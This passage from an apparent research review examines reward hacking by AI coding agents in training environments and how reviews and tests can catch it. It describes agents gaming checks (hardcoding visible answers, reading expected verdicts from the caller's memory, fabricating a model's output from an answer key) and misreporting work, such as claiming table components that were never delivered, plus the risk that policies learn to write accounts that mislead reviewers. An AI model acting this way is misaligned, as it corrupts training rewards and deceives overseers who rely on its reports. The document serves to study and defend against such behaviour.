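The way to fix constant answers is to repair the task, because the agent broke no rule and used no secret. Most of the loose tests that Houlamy and colleagues found need the same fix. Two graphics tasks compared the submitted picture with a reference and accepted a single-pixel image. In another task, the agent had to recover a neural network's weights by querying it, and the test accepted an empty row.

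Stronger tests don't always help. Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the ones that agents could see. On the database task, the gap between the visible and the withheld tests fell from 35 to 9 percentage points, but on the C compiler task it grew by 25 points. They think that richer tests help agents that could do the work but lacked the feedback, and can make things worse when the combinations are too hard for the agent. The withheld tests are also a finite set, so even a gap of zero doesn't prove that the software is correct.

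### Whether a review should change the verdict

When neither a rule nor a test can settle the question, someone can review how the agent did the work. It is less clear whether the review's result should change the reward.

Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that had to write a function that decides whether two mathematical answers are equivalent, run a small language model on a set of problems, and report the model's accuracy. The agent's function contained the answers to the visible examples. For other inputs, it looked for the expected verdict in the memory of the program that called it. The agent also made up the model's output from the answer key. It wrote only to its own workspace while it worked, so BenchShield's structural checks found nothing wrong.

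A language-model reviewer received the files, their edit history and a statement of the task's purpose, and concluded that the agent had violated the task. BenchShield lets this finding change its verdict on the run. Without the finding, the verdict would have been "inconclusive", which is also what an honest agent gets on a badly built task. To protect honest agents, the reviewer must blame the task's design unless the evidence points to the agent, and a finding counts only after a trusted component accepts it.

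Houlamy and colleagues take the opposite position for SplitBench. They would let people or automated monitors read the logs and use the findings to inform a human decision. They do not want the findings to change the verdict automatically, because the agent writes its own transcript and could mislead whoever reads it. The relay keeps a trusted record of every request to the model, which proves what the agent wrote but not that it was true. In Ma and colleagues' study, for example, the agent that delivered no library reported that it had implemented reusable table components, including sorting and selection.

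Training strengthens both arguments. If a review can't change the reward, the optimizer reinforces the fraud before a person reads about it, and no team can read 100,000 transcripts. If a review can change the reward, the policy gets more reward whenever its account of the work satisfies the reviewer, so it may learn to write convincing accounts, whether the reviewer is a person or a model.

During the Avalon-M1 run, Zarov and colleagues used reviews mainly to repair the grading. In each audit, they looked for many sessions with exactly the same score, which usually means a constant answer. They also rebuilt the submitted work from the log of edits for the three best sessions in each of the 147 environments and checked what it did. This covered about 440 of the 10,000 to 100,000 sessions in each audit. A misleading account of the work has little effect on this kind of review, but the policy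 has already trained on the wrong rewards by the time the repair is ready.

A trainer who wants to act before the next update could have a reviewer raise suspicions and use a separate check to confirm them. If the reviewer suspects a lookup table, the trainer can run the program on fresh inputs and base the reward on the result. If it suspects that a library is unused, the trainer can disable the library to find out. If it suspects copied labels, the trainer can look for the download in the proxy's log. Confirming suspicions this way limits the damage when the reviewer wrongly accuses honest work. But a reviewer that the agent has misled will raise no suspicion, so the trainer should also run the checks on a random sample. None of these checks would reveal an agent that remembered the labels, because it downloads nothing and its answers are correct.
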